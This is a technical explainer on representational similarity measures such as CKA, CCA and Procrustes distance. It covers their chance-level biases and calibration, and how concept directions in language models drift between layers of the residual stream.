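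Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and repeating the calculation with a covariance Σ replaces d with the effective dimension D. CKA therefore needs far fewer inputs than CCA. With D = 100, about 1,900 inputs keep the chance level below 0.05. But D, and therefore the chance level, can differ between places in the same model. With Reblitz-Richardson's effective dimensions for Llama-3.1-8B, 100 prompts would give a chance level of 0.09 at the token just before the answer and 0.50 at the end of the request, so raw CKA scores at the two positions are not comparable.

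CKA is also inflated for related layers. Gröger and colleagues prove that when two layers' coordinates consist partly of a shared signal and partly of independent noise, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever its true value. In their setup, if the true CKA is 0.25, the expected score for 1,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions is about 0.85. Two unrelated layers of the same size would score 0.80, so most of the 0.85 comes from the size of the matrices.

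Murphy and colleagues saw the effect when they compared two image-recognition networks with fMRI and MEG recordings of people looking at the same pictures. For MEG, ordinary CKA was just as high after they shuffled which recording went with which picture. For fMRI, it was only slightly higher with the correct order than with the shuffled one.

### Estimators that correct the bias

Debiased CKA removes the diagonals. Let K̃ and L̃ be the tables of dot products with zeros on the diagonal, and let **1** be a column of n ones. Debiased CKA replaces ‖YᵀX‖² with

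[ tr(K̃L̃) + (**1**ᵀK̃**1**)(**1**ᵀL̃**1**) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 **1**ᵀK̃L̃**1** / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

The second and third terms account for the centering. Each term in the denominator has the same formula, with K̃ or L̃ used twice. The resulting score can be negative, and unrelated layers score close to 0. In the brain comparison, the score was zero for random and shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly ordered fMRI recordings. For MEG, the score showed no similarity, so the high ordinary CKA there was entirely an artefact.

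Debiased CKA corrects for a limited number of inputs, but it assumes that we have measured every neuron. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it gives scores that are too low if we record only some of them. For two populations with effective dimension γ, each sampled at Q neurons, it multiplies the true CKA by about

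1 / (1 + (γ − 1)/Q)

With γ = 300 and Q = 200, two identical representations would score only 0.40. Their estimator also leaves out products in which a neuron appears twice, which removes most of this error. The problem mainly affects brain recordings, since we can read every coordinate of a language model. It would affect language models too if someone stored only a random subset of the coordinates to save memory.

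Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no completely unbiased estimator. They study the squared distance between the two centered tables instead of the cosine, and this distance does have an unbiased estimator. With M inputs and N₁ and N₂ sampled neurons, the variance of the estimate is at most a constant times (squared distance × ε + ε²), where ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂. This bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary, so complicated inputs such as natural images don't require exponentially more data.

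The drawback is that a distance depends on scale. If one layer's activations are exactly twice another's, their CKA is 1 but their distance isn't zero. Anyone comparing layers of a residual stream whose activations grow with depth would need to rescale them first. Xiong and colleagues don't argue that the distance is a better measure in general.

### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity score. It estimates the chance level directly from the data:

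1. Compute the score s for the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each activation in X now has a partner from a random input, and recompute the score. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores, including the real one, and take the 191st from the bottom as the threshold τ. At most 5% of unrelated pairs of layers will score above it.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

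Shuffling breaks only the link between the two layers and keeps the width, the covariance and the number of inputs the same. In the case above with a true CKA of 0.25, s is about 0.853 and τ is a little over 0.804, so the calibrated score is just under 0.25.

Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. For two models with 32 layers each, this is a search over 1,024 pairs, which raises the chance level as it does for cosines. To account for this, we have to repeat the search when we build the null distribution. For each shuffle, we apply the same reordering to all layers of the second model, compute all 1,024 scores and keep the maximum. We then set the threshold from these maxima. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the search raises the chance level less than 1,024 independent comparisons would, and using one reordering for all layers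 preserves that similarity. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores.

Shuffling assumes that inputs are interchangeable, which isn't true of activations at several tokens of one text, because they resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the comparison. The shuffle must then preserve this resemblance, for instance by moving whole blocks of equal length. Xiong and colleagues also point out that shuffling can't correct for a biased sample of inputs or neurons.

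The null hypothesis is also very easy to reject for two layers of the same transformer, because both belong to the same residual stream. A score above the threshold is therefore expected, though calibration does make the size of the score more meaningful.

### Do models converge on the same representations?

Calibration has had its largest effect on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks become more alike as they grow, even if some learn from text and others from images. Larger models are usually wider, which raises chance similarity, and deeper, which adds more layer pairs to compare.

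Gröger and colleagues repeated the original analysis with 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 combinations of a language model and a vision model. The ratio of width to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. For each combination, they took the highest score over all pairs of layers. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. Calibration also removed the trend in scores from SVCCA and from fitting a rotation between the two spaces.

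Scores based on nearest neighbours stayed correlated with capability. Mutual k-nearest neighbours finds the k inputs closest to each input in both models and measures the share that appears in both lists. For n inputs, its chance level is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width and is about 0.01 for the k = 10 used here. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. More capable models agreed more on which inputs are close together, but apparently not on how close they are. A version of CKA that emphasises small distances showed no similarity after calibration.

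Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on shared neighbourhoods. The results support it for images, and a smaller comparison with video models gives some support, though only the larger video models showed the trend. The results don't rule out convergence in the overall geometry, because a correlation of 0.45 isn't zero, and a chance level this high makes a modest similarity between wide models hard to detect with 1,024 inputs.

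## Why can two layers look almost identical while one concept's direction changes?

Two layers can have a CKA of 0.99 even if a concept's direction has turned by 90° between them, or if the second layer no longer represents the concept at all. One reason is that CKA and CCA ignore rotations by design. The other is that CKA gives almost no weight to directions along which the activations vary little.

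### Rotations leave the score at 1

CKA compares two tables of dot products between inputs, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. If Y is a rotated copy of X, then Y = XR, where RRᵀ is the identity matrix. This gives L = XRRᵀXᵀ = K, so CKA is exactly 1. CCA also gives 1, because a readout of Y can undo the rotation.

Suppose the rotation turns each activation (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) into (−x₂, x₁, x₃, …). A concept direction of (1, 0, 0, …) becomes (0, 1, 0, …), so the cosine between the old and new directions is 0. A probe that reads the first coordinate now gets −x₂, which may be unrelated to the concept. The other coordinates stay the same, so one concept's direction can turn by 90° while most of the space doesn't move. If d is even, we can pair all the coordinates and rotate every pair this way, which turns every direction by 90°. In both cases, CKA and CCA between the original and rotated activations are 1.

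Comparisons between separately trained models have to ignore rotations, because their coordinates generally don't match. Ignoring rotations also makes sense when the claim is that a direction stays the same after one space is mapped to another. But layers of one transformer share a residual stream, so their coordinates can be compared directly, and CKA discards that information. A high CKA therefore doesn't show whether a probe from one layer will work at another without such a mapping.

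### Small components hardly count

Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances along the principal components of X, and let Y be a copy of X without component j. In the coordinates of the principal components, XᵀX/n is a diagonal matrix of the variances. YᵀX/n and YᵀY/n are the same matrix with a zero in place of λⱼ. The formula for CKA then gives

CKA = Σᵢ≠ⱼ λᵢ² / √(Σλᵢ² · Σᵢ≠ⱼ λᵢ²) = √(1 − λⱼ²/Σλᵢ²)

Suppose one component has a variance of 100 and a hundred others have a variance of 1 each, so the squared variances sum to 10,000 + 100 = 10,100. One of the small components carries the concept, with a value of 1 on texts with the concept and −1 on texts without it. Deleting this component reduces a perfect probe to guessing, but CKA only falls to √(1 − 1/10,100) ≈ 0.99995. Even deleting all hundred small components, which hold half of the total variance, leaves a CKA of about 0.995.

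If component j holds a share p of the total variance, the formula becomes √(1 − p²D), where D is the effective dimension. With D = 100, deleting a component that holds 1% of the variance leaves a CKA of 0.995.

CCA averages over all directions equally, regardless of their variance. If we replace the concept's component with random noise, the mean canonical correlation falls from 1 to about 100/101, or 0.99.

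### Do the scores notice damage to a task?

Procrustes distance is an older measure that also ignores rotations but gives small components more weight than CKA does. It rotates one layer's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. To put it on a scale similar to CKA's, we can treat each activation matrix as one long vector and take the cosine after the best rotation. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that this cosine depends on a component's variance, whereas CKA depends on the variance squared. The table shows the difference in the example above.

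| What we delete | CKA | Cosine after the best rotation |
|---|---|---|
| One small component | 0.99995 | 0.9975 |
| All hundred small components | 0.995 | 0.71 |
| The large component | 0.10 | 0.71 |

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether such scores detect deletions that affect performance on a task. They took activations from the last layer of BERT, which has 768 coordinates, and deleted principal components one after another, starting with the smallest. They trained probes on the remaining components to classify sentence sentiment. They counted a deletion as detectable once the similarity score between the damaged and original layers fell below the score between corresponding layers of two networks trained from different random seeds. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give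 50%.

| Score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

CKA detected the damage only when about 23 components were left. PWCCA was the most sensitive, but it was also strongly affected by the random seed. It gave a lower similarity score to the seventh layers of two networks with different seeds than to the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

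Ding and colleagues then measured how well each score ranks representations by how much accuracy they lose relative to the best one. For deleted components, the rank correlation was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. When the representations came from different layers and seeds, it was 0.91 for CKA, 0.89 for Procrustes and 0.83 for PWCCA. Procrustes was the most consistent across the two comparisons. But no score predicted accuracy on unusual test sentences well when both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied, with rank correlations below 0.25.

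These tests used models that are small by current standards, but the role of squared variance in CKA is the same in any model. They also removed hundreds of components at once, which is much easier to notice than the loss of one concept. In the example, losing the concept changes the Procrustes score about fifty times as much as the CKA score, but a Procrustes score of 0.9975 would still make the layers look nearly identical.

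Cloos and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted it until its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains was close to 1. In one dataset, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of dots. Even with a CKA near 1, the artificial data encoded which of the two was relevant less well than the recordings did. The score at which the artificial data encoded the task information differed between measures and datasets, so there was no general threshold for a good score.

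### One example can dominate the score

CKA can also fail in the opposite way, by giving a very low score to two layers that are equally useful. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove a general result about moving some of the inputs' activations while leaving the rest in place. If we copy a layer and move one example's activation very far away, that activation's dot product with itself dominates the copy's table of dot products. If the activation had a typical length before the move, CKA then approaches about √D/n. With 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 100, the limit is about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 activations are identical in both layers.

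They confirmed this on an image classifier with the activations of 10,000 images. Moving one image's activations far enough drove CKA towards 0, although one image can change the classifier's accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. They also moved the activations of all the images in one class without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly fell to almost 0, while the same linear classifier still classified both versions with over 90% accuracy.

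Davari and colleagues could retrain a network to have nearly any pattern of CKA between its layers. Accuracy was 85.9% in the original network, 85.5% in a version retrained to raise the similarity between all layers, and 85.4% in another retrained to lower it. They note that such shifts needn't occur in most applications, and they advise against relying on CKA alone, not against using it.

In language models, however, a few tokens have extreme activations from an early layer until a late one. If the sample includes such tokens, CKA can drop sharply where the extreme values appear or disappear. Between two layers where they persist, the same few tokens dominate both tables, so CKA is close to 1 however much the other tokens' activations change. A similar effect has misled researchers. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found large blocks of similar layers in very wide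 or deep image networks, and Davari and colleagues cite later work that traced these blocks to a few dominant images.

*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) shows how much detail linear CKA can miss in a current language model, Qwen3-8B. Linear CKA divided the model's layers into two clear blocks but showed no finer structure from layer 6 to layer 36, where two other scores did. One used the top 512 principal components. The other grouped tokens into clusters at each layer and checked whether the same pairs of tokens shared a cluster in different layers.

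They also tested whether each layer's closest match was one of its direct neighbours. Averaged over nine models, this was true for 97.8% of layers with linear CKA and 99.7% with the cluster-based score, so both could put layers in order. But the neighbour's score was only 1.3 standard deviations above the layer's average score with CKA, compared with 2.5 with the cluster-based score. A weakness of the cluster-based score is that the clustering typically left more than half of the tokens unassigned.

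### An average over many possible tasks

In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) interpret CKA and CCA in a way that explains why these measures are so uninformative about a single concept. Let z be a list of target values, one for each input, such as 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. For each layer, we find the best linear readout of z, with a penalty to keep the readout small. We then take the dot product of the two readouts' scores over all inputs, which is large if both layers predict z strongly and in the same way.

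For linear CKA, the penalty applies to the squared length of the weights. The best readout of X is then proportional to Xᵀz. If half of the labels are 1 and half are −1, this is the sum of the activations in one class minus the sum in the other, so it points along the difference-of-means direction δ. The scores are proportional to XXᵀz = Kz, and the agreement between the layers is proportional to

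zᵀKLz

Suppose we label each input by tossing a coin. The average agreement is then the sum of the products of matching entries in K and L, which is the numerator of CKA. Normalizing by each layer's average agreement with itself gives CKA. If we penalize the variance of the scores instead of the length of the weights, the same calculation gives the mean squared canonical correlation.

CKA is therefore an average over all possible ways of labelling the inputs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to divide 1,000 statements into two classes. One of them is the division into true and false, but almost all of them mean nothing to us. In the example with the deleted component, the agreement for the concept's own labels is exactly 0, but CKA is 0.99995 because the agreement for most random labellings depends mainly on the large component.

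Harvey and colleagues also show how to calculate the agreement for the best and worst possible tasks, but to support a claim about truthfulness, we need the agreement for truthfulness.

### Does a similar representation mean a similar function?

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that if two representations contain exactly the same information about the input, they also contain the same information about anything computed from it, so in theory they must support the same tasks. Solving one task equally well doesn't imply that two models' representations are equivalent, since the models can discard different irrelevant details. The proof requires exact equivalence, so it doesn't apply to two layers with a CKA of 0.99995.

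Almudévar and Ortega also explain a weakness of model stitching, which feeds one model's activations into the later layers of another through a fitted map. Stitching has to work in both directions to show that two representations contain the same information about a task. Within one network, the network itself already maps earlier layers to later ones, so only stitching in the reverse direction shows what information the later layer has lost.

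Even successful stitching can be misleading. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) studied image classifiers that could be stitched together even though they relied on different visual cues. They exposed the difference by fitting the stitching map on artificial images that the first model could hardly distinguish from real ones.

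A low similarity score doesn't show that two networks do different things, either. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks with two linear layers. As with queries and keys in attention, the second layer can undo an invertible change to the first layer's weights, so the hidden activations change but the output stays the same. They used this freedom to arrange the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. They did much the same in a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits, without changing its predictions on the training images.

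In the linear networks, similarity scores reliably reflected function only for solutions that kept the weights or activations as small as possible, because this constraint determines the table of similarities between inputs. These solutions are also the most robust to noise in the weights. Training may favour them, but the analysis doesn't show that it does in language models.

Results on trained networks are mixed. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) found digit classifiers that CKA and RSA scores didn't distinguish, but whose units responded differently and formed different circuits. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reports that factors irrelevant to the task affect both scores, but that corrected versions recover a shared geometry that matters for the task. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) found that pairs of language models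 with higher CKA also had higher mutual information when they composed haiku or brainstormed holidays. This is evidence that CKA can track behaviour on average across many pairs of models, but it doesn't show which concepts a given pair shares.

### What a whole-layer score can support

A whole-layer score such as CKA is suitable for claims about whole layers. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to match layers between networks trained from different seeds and to find image networks that were too deep to benefit from their extra layers. A high CKA, after correction for chance, supports the claim that two layers arrange inputs similarly along their main directions of variation.

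It can also rule out the loss of a large component. The deletion formula gives the highest CKA that any layer can have with X if no linear readout of that layer correlates with component j. So if we observe a CKA of c, the second layer must retain some trace of every component for which

λⱼ²/Σλᵢ² > 1 − c²

For c = 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.0975. With an effective dimension of 100, this covers components that hold more than about 3% of the variance. A concept that lies mostly in smaller components could disappear completely and the CKA could still be 0.95.

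### Scores that target the concept

The most direct alternative is to use the concept's own labels in the calculation of Harvey and colleagues:

1. Compute the difference-of-means direction at each layer from half of the inputs.
2. Score the other half at both layers.
3. Correlate the two sets of scores within each class, so that the labels themselves don't create the agreement.

The correlation between scores from two separate estimates of the direction at the same layer gives a ceiling for the result. If the result is close to that ceiling, both layers rank the texts in nearly the same way. Rotations don't affect the result, so a claim about coordinates also needs the cosine between the two directions.

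We can also restrict the inputs to pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, and subtract each pair's average activation from both members. This removes much of the variation due to topic and style, so CKA on the remaining activations depends mainly on the concept. Kolling and colleagues (2023) propose a version of CKA that gives each input its own score, which would reveal a single displaced example.

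In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that the choice of inputs can change how similar models appear. They compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.897 on problems that few models solved and 0.830 on problems that most models solved. We would expect the opposite if models became alike by getting answers right. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

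The choice of layers mattered even more. CKA averaged 0.875 before the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 after it. But these scores weren't corrected for chance, and each group contained only about 200 problems. Models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, higher than the 0.612 for trained models, so a high score here isn't evidence that the models learned the same thing.

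For a concept with several dimensions, we can instead find the concept's subspace at each layer, project the activations onto it and apply CCA to the projections. This also lowers the correlation expected by chance. With 1,000 inputs and nine dimensions per layer, the mean squared canonical correlation between unrelated projections is about 0.009.

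## Should directions from different layers be compared directly or through a learned map?

Within one transformer, a concept's directions at layers 10 and 20 have the same number of coordinates, so we can compute their cosine directly. This tests whether the direction stayed the same. We can also fit a map from layer 10's activations to layer 20's, apply it to the layer 10 direction, and compare the result with the direction found at layer 20. This tests whether the direction changed in the same way as the activations overall.

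Researchers disagree about whether directions from different layers can be compared directly. Nguyen and colleagues, whose steering vectors make models disclose that they used a hint, argue that they can, because layers add to the same residual stream. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, treat each direction as specific to its layer and compare different concepts only within the same layer.

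### What the residual stream preserves

Let hₗ be the activation after layer l, and uₗ the update that the next layer adds:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + uₗ

The term hₗ passes through unchanged, so coordinate 7 keeps its old value, plus anything the layer adds there. This fixes how the coordinates of different layers line up. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* notes that we can rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights so that the model computes the same function. But that rotation turns the directions at every layer in the same way, so cosines between layers don't change. If we rotated layer 10 by R and layer 11 by a different rotation S, we would have to multiply the copied term by SRᵀ, and an ordinary transformer has no weights on the path that copies it.

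Some evidence suggests that layers use the stream in similar ways. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* cites earlier work in which models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy when researchers deleted a layer or swapped two adjacent ones. This would be surprising if each layer needed its input in a very different format.

Even when layers share coordinates, a layer can move a concept by subtracting its value from one coordinate and adding it to another. The cosine then correctly drops, but it can't show whether the layer moved only this concept or did the same to everything.

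### Why chance is the wrong baseline

The difference-of-means direction follows the same rule as the activations. If Δ is the difference between the two classes' mean updates, then δₗ₊₁ = δₗ + Δ. Suppose Δ is perpendicular to δₗ and q times as long. Then

cos(δₗ, δₗ₊₁) = 1/√(1 + q²)

An update half as long as the direction gives a cosine of 0.89. This calculation doesn't use the meaning of the classes, so it also applies to a direction between two random batches of texts.

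At a width of 4,096, the cosine between two unrelated directions has a standard deviation of 0.016. A cosine of 0.89 between adjacent layers is therefore more than 50 standard deviations above chance, but an arbitrary direction and its counterpart in the next layer might have a cosine just as high. That cosine is the useful baseline.

Gangloff measured this for his mathematical concepts. He built 20 pseudo-concepts, each from 90 texts drawn at random from the whole collection, and computed their vectors at every layer as he had for the real concepts. A real concept's vectors at adjacent layers had a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90, and the similarity decayed over about 10 or 11 layers. The figures for the pseudo-concepts were the same. Gangloff concludes that the drift is a property of the residual stream, not of the concepts.

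We can also estimate this baseline without drawing any batches. Let Σₗ and Σₘ be the covariances of the activations at layers l and m, and let C be the covariance between the coordinates at layer l and those at layer m. For a direction between two random batches, the expected dot product is proportional to tr C and the squared lengths to tr Σₗ and tr Σₘ, so

baseline cosine ≈ tr C / √(tr Σₗ · tr Σₘ)

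The number of texts cancels out of the formula. If the updates are uncorrelated with the activations they are added to, tr C equals tr Σₗ, and the baseline depends only on how much the total variance grows. Growth of 25% per layer again gives a baseline of 0.89. The formula is less reliable when one coordinate dominates the variance, because the cosine then varies a lot between draws.

The baseline matters for sampling noise too. Researchers usually compute a concept's direction from the same texts at both layers, and the stream carries the error in the first estimate forward along with the concept. If both estimates have reliability r, then

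observed cosine ≈ r × (cosine of the true directions) + (1 − r) × (cosine of the noise)

Gangloff reports a split-half reliability of about 0.70 in the middle layers, which would cap the cosine between directions estimated from separate texts. When the estimates at both layers use the same texts, the observed cosine can still be 0.89. The pseudo-concepts, which are pure noise, also have a cosine of about 0.89, so the formula gives about 0.89 for the true directions too.

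### How fast directions change

Published measurements differ widely.

| Directions | Layers apart | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical concepts, four models (Gangloff) | 1 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Same | 4 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| Risk-taking, four models (Kocielnik and colleagues) | 2 | about 0.5 |
| Same | 8 | near chance |
| 17 concepts, 29 models (*Geometric Evolution Maps*) | start to end of a segment | 0.285 on average |
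| Admitting to a hint, three of four vectors in Gemma-3 12B (Nguyen and colleagues) | 3 to 29 | 0.49 to 0.82 |

The distance between layers explains part of the spread in cosines. If every layer adds a perpendicular update of the same relative size, the cosines multiply from layer to layer. A cosine of 0.89 per layer gives 0.63 after four layers, which is within the range Gangloff measured. The risk-taking directions follow the same pattern but diverge faster, since a cosine of 0.5 for every two layers gives 0.06 after eight.

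The average of 0.285 is measured across many more layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* measures how well each layer separates texts with and without a concept, divides the network into segments at the low points of that curve, and compares the directions at the first and last layers of each segment. Each concept has 2.21 segments on average, which together cover the whole network, so a segment in a 24-layer model typically spans about 11 layers. At Gangloff's rate, the cosine after 11 layers would be 0.28, so the two results may describe similar rates of drift. Longer segments tend to have lower cosines (a correlation of −0.53), and the paper points out that dividing the network differently would change the average even if the models stayed the same.

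The paper also argues that the rotation is real, because two halves of the same data agreed at about 0.97 at the layer of greatest separation. It acknowledges that this comparison is uneven, because segments start where separation is weak and estimates are noisier. But if the errors at the two layers were independent, reliability at the starting layer would have to be only about 0.08 for noise alone to produce 0.285, which is implausible with 250 pairs of texts per concept. Most of the rotation is therefore probably real, but a split-half test can't show whether it exceeds the drift of a pseudo-concept.

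Trivial comparisons inflate one of the paper's other results, an average cosine of 0.906 between the direction at the end of a segment and the direction one layer later. For 493 of the 1,091 segments, there was no later layer, so the calculation compared the final layer with itself and returned 1. The average over the remaining 598 was 0.828.

The faster drift of the risk-taking directions is harder to explain. Kocielnik and colleagues built directions in nine ways, including from instructions to take risks, personality descriptions and the models' own choices in a card game. One method produced directions that still had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 when they were 14 to 16 layers apart. It averaged activations over the model's own responses in a bold or cautious persona, while the standard method uses only the last token of the prompt. Activations at that token also carry information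 used to predict the next word, and this information may change more with depth. That explanation is untested, and without pseudo-concepts from the same prompts we can't tell whether risk-taking directions drift faster than anything else at that token.

### The unusually stable directions in Gemma

In Gemma-3 12B, by contrast, two vectors were much more similar than the distance between their layers would predict. Nguyen and colleagues took each vector from the layer where a probe best detected whether the model had mentioned the hint. This was layer 15 for a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, layer 12 for a hint in the prompt's metadata, and layer 41 for an unethical insider tip. The professor and insider vectors had a cosine of 0.82, although they were 26 layers apart. If the cosine were multiplied by 0.89 at each layer, we would expect about 0.05 at that distance, even if both vectors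 represented the same concept. The professor and metadata vectors were only three layers apart but had a lower cosine, 0.65.

An outlier coordinate could be one reason the preference probes in Gemma-3-27B kept a cosine of at least 0.5 between layers 29 and 59. In Gemma-3-4B, a model from the same family, a single coordinate held about nine tenths of the squared length of the negation direction. If one coordinate has the same sign in two vectors and holds 50% to 80% of each one's squared length, their cosine is 0.5 to 0.8 even if the other coordinates are unrelated. Recomputing the probes' cosines without the largest coordinates would show how much of the stability depends on them.

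The vectors also differ from one another in both layer and hint. The fourth vector, for a hint about how the answer would be graded, came from layer 7 and did not align with the other three. The early layer or the noisier data behind this vector is a more likely explanation than a difference in how the model handles that hint, because when Nguyen and colleagues built vectors for all four hints from template answers at a single layer, 24, the grading vector had cosines of 0.87 to 0.94 with the others.

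Noise in the estimated directions can also look like an effect of layer. In Gemma-3 4B, the metadata and grading vectors came from layers 32 and 33 and had a cosine of 0.05, while the template versions at layer 17 had a cosine of 0.95. A direction rarely rotates by almost 90° between adjacent layers, so the original vectors probably differ mostly because of how the researchers estimated them. To study the effect of depth, we need to use the same concept, texts and method at every layer.

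The sign of the cosine is also worth keeping. *Geometric Evolution Maps* and Kocielnik and colleagues both report absolute cosines, so a direction that reversed completely between two layers would count as perfectly stable. When the class labels are fixed, such a reversal is a real change, and a probe carried from one layer to the other would rank examples backwards.

### Averaging over layers

To get one number for the similarity of two concepts over several layers, we can compute their cosine within each layer and average the results, or average each concept's vectors over the layers and take one cosine. In the data of Kocielnik and colleagues, the results of the two methods differed by a factor of about eight. They recommend averaging the within-layer cosines, because a rotation that affects both concepts then cancels out. Averaging the vectors first combines nearly perpendicular vectors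 from different layers, which they say destroys the relationship between the concepts.

A short calculation shows when this happens. Take vectors of length 1 at L layers. Let c be the cosine between A and B within a layer, x the cosine between A at one layer and B at another, and ρ the cosine between one concept's vectors at two different layers. If these values are the same throughout,

cosine of the averages = (c + (L − 1)x) / (1 + (L − 1)ρ)

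With eight layers, averaging the vectors before comparing them mixes 8 comparisons within layers with 56 between layers. If both concepts turn together, x is about ρc, and the formula gives c. It also gives c if vectors from different layers are perpendicular (ρ = x = 0). Rotation alone is therefore not enough to produce an eightfold gap.

Changes of sign can make the average absolute cosine across layers larger than the cosine we get by averaging the vectors first. If the cosine between A and B is 0.4 at half of the layers and −0.4 at the other half, the average absolute cosine is 0.4, but the positive and negative terms cancel when we average the vectors first. The same happens with small cosines that scatter around zero.

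Averaging each direction across layers before comparing them can also make two directions look more similar than they are at any layer. Suppose A is (1, 0) at two layers, while B is (0.6, 0.8) at the first and (0.6, −0.8) at the second. The cosine is 0.6 within each layer, but the averages are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0), which have a cosine of 1. Plotting the signed within-layer cosines against depth avoids both problems.

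### Drifting directions, stable relations

Each concept's direction drifts from layer to layer, but the angles between directions hardly change. Gangloff computed the cosines between all pairs of concepts at each layer and correlated the resulting tables across layers, a form of RSA. The correlation was 0.98 to 0.99 from about a quarter of the way through the network to the second-to-last layer. A shared rotation would produce this pattern, because rotating every vector in the same way preserves the angles between them.

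Kocielnik and colleagues found something similar for risk-taking. At every depth tested, directions that change a model's questionnaire answers were nearly perpendicular to those that change its choices in the card game. The types of the two directions being compared explained 60% of the variation in similarity, and depth explained only another 4.5 percentage points. However, directions of the same type became more alike over the first half of the network.

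A high correlation between tables is weak evidence about any single concept. With 136 concepts there are 9,180 pairs, and each concept appears in 135 of them, or 1.5%, so all of one concept's relations could change while the correlation stayed close to 1. Gangloff warns that using the same texts at every layer may inflate the correlation, because the tables share sampling noise.

### Four kinds of map

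If the whole space moves between layers, we can try to describe the movement with a matrix. Let xᵢ and yᵢ be matching vectors at the two layers, such as activations for the same text or directions for the same concept. The table gives the degrees of freedom of each map for a width of 4,096.

| Map | What it minimises | Numbers free to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nothing | 0 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes, R | Σ‖Rxᵢ − yᵢ‖², with RᵀR equal to the identity | 8.4 million |
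| Ridge regression, W | Σ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖² | 16.8 million |
| Average Jacobian, J | Nothing; it comes from the model's derivatives | 0 |

Comparing directions directly means using the identity as the map between layers. The logit lens, a tool that decodes an intermediate activation into words as if it were the final one, also uses the identity map.

Orthogonal Procrustes uses the same best-fitting rotation, possibly with a reflection, as the Procrustes distance. To find it, we form the matrix Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ, write its singular value decomposition as USVᵀ, and set R = UVᵀ. R preserves all lengths and angles, so it can't change the distance between two concepts.

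Ridge regression can also stretch the space, shrink it or collapse dimensions. The penalty λ keeps the entries of W small. Without it, if the training vectors xᵢ are linearly independent and fewer than the dimensions, W can send each xᵢ exactly to its yᵢ, whatever the yᵢ are, so the cosine on the training data is always 1. A Procrustes map can fit the training vectors exactly only if they have the same lengths and mutual angles at both layers, so a good Procrustes fit to many concepts is more informative.

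*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes the average Jacobian as the derivative of the final activations with respect to an activation at an earlier layer, averaged over ordinary text. Computing it requires no pairs of matching vectors. The paper contrasts it with the tuned lens, which fits a linear map plus a constant for each layer. Gangloff computed the Jacobian on 128-token excerpts of BBC news articles, averaging over each token's effect on itself and on later tokens. For a single layer and a single token, the derivative is the identity plus the derivative of the layer's update. Comparing directions directly keeps only the identity and ignores how the update changes with the layer's input.

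The Jacobian therefore predicts the effect of pushing an activation along a direction. The concept's direction at the later layer can still differ from this prediction, because later layers also add information about the concept from other tokens.

An average can also hide variation between tokens. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a steering vector at one layer to make a model better at mathematics, then recorded how it shifted the activations at later layers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one layer later, the shifts at individual tokens had cosines of at least 0.8 with the average shift. The cosines then fell, but stayed above 0.3, and rose again near the output. One matrix should therefore describe the effect on the next layer well, but may be less accurate for layers further away.

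Sinii and colleagues also found that these shifts were nearly perpendicular to the steering vectors they trained at the later layers. This is weak evidence that a concept moved, because even vectors trained at the same layer can differ if they start from different random seeds.

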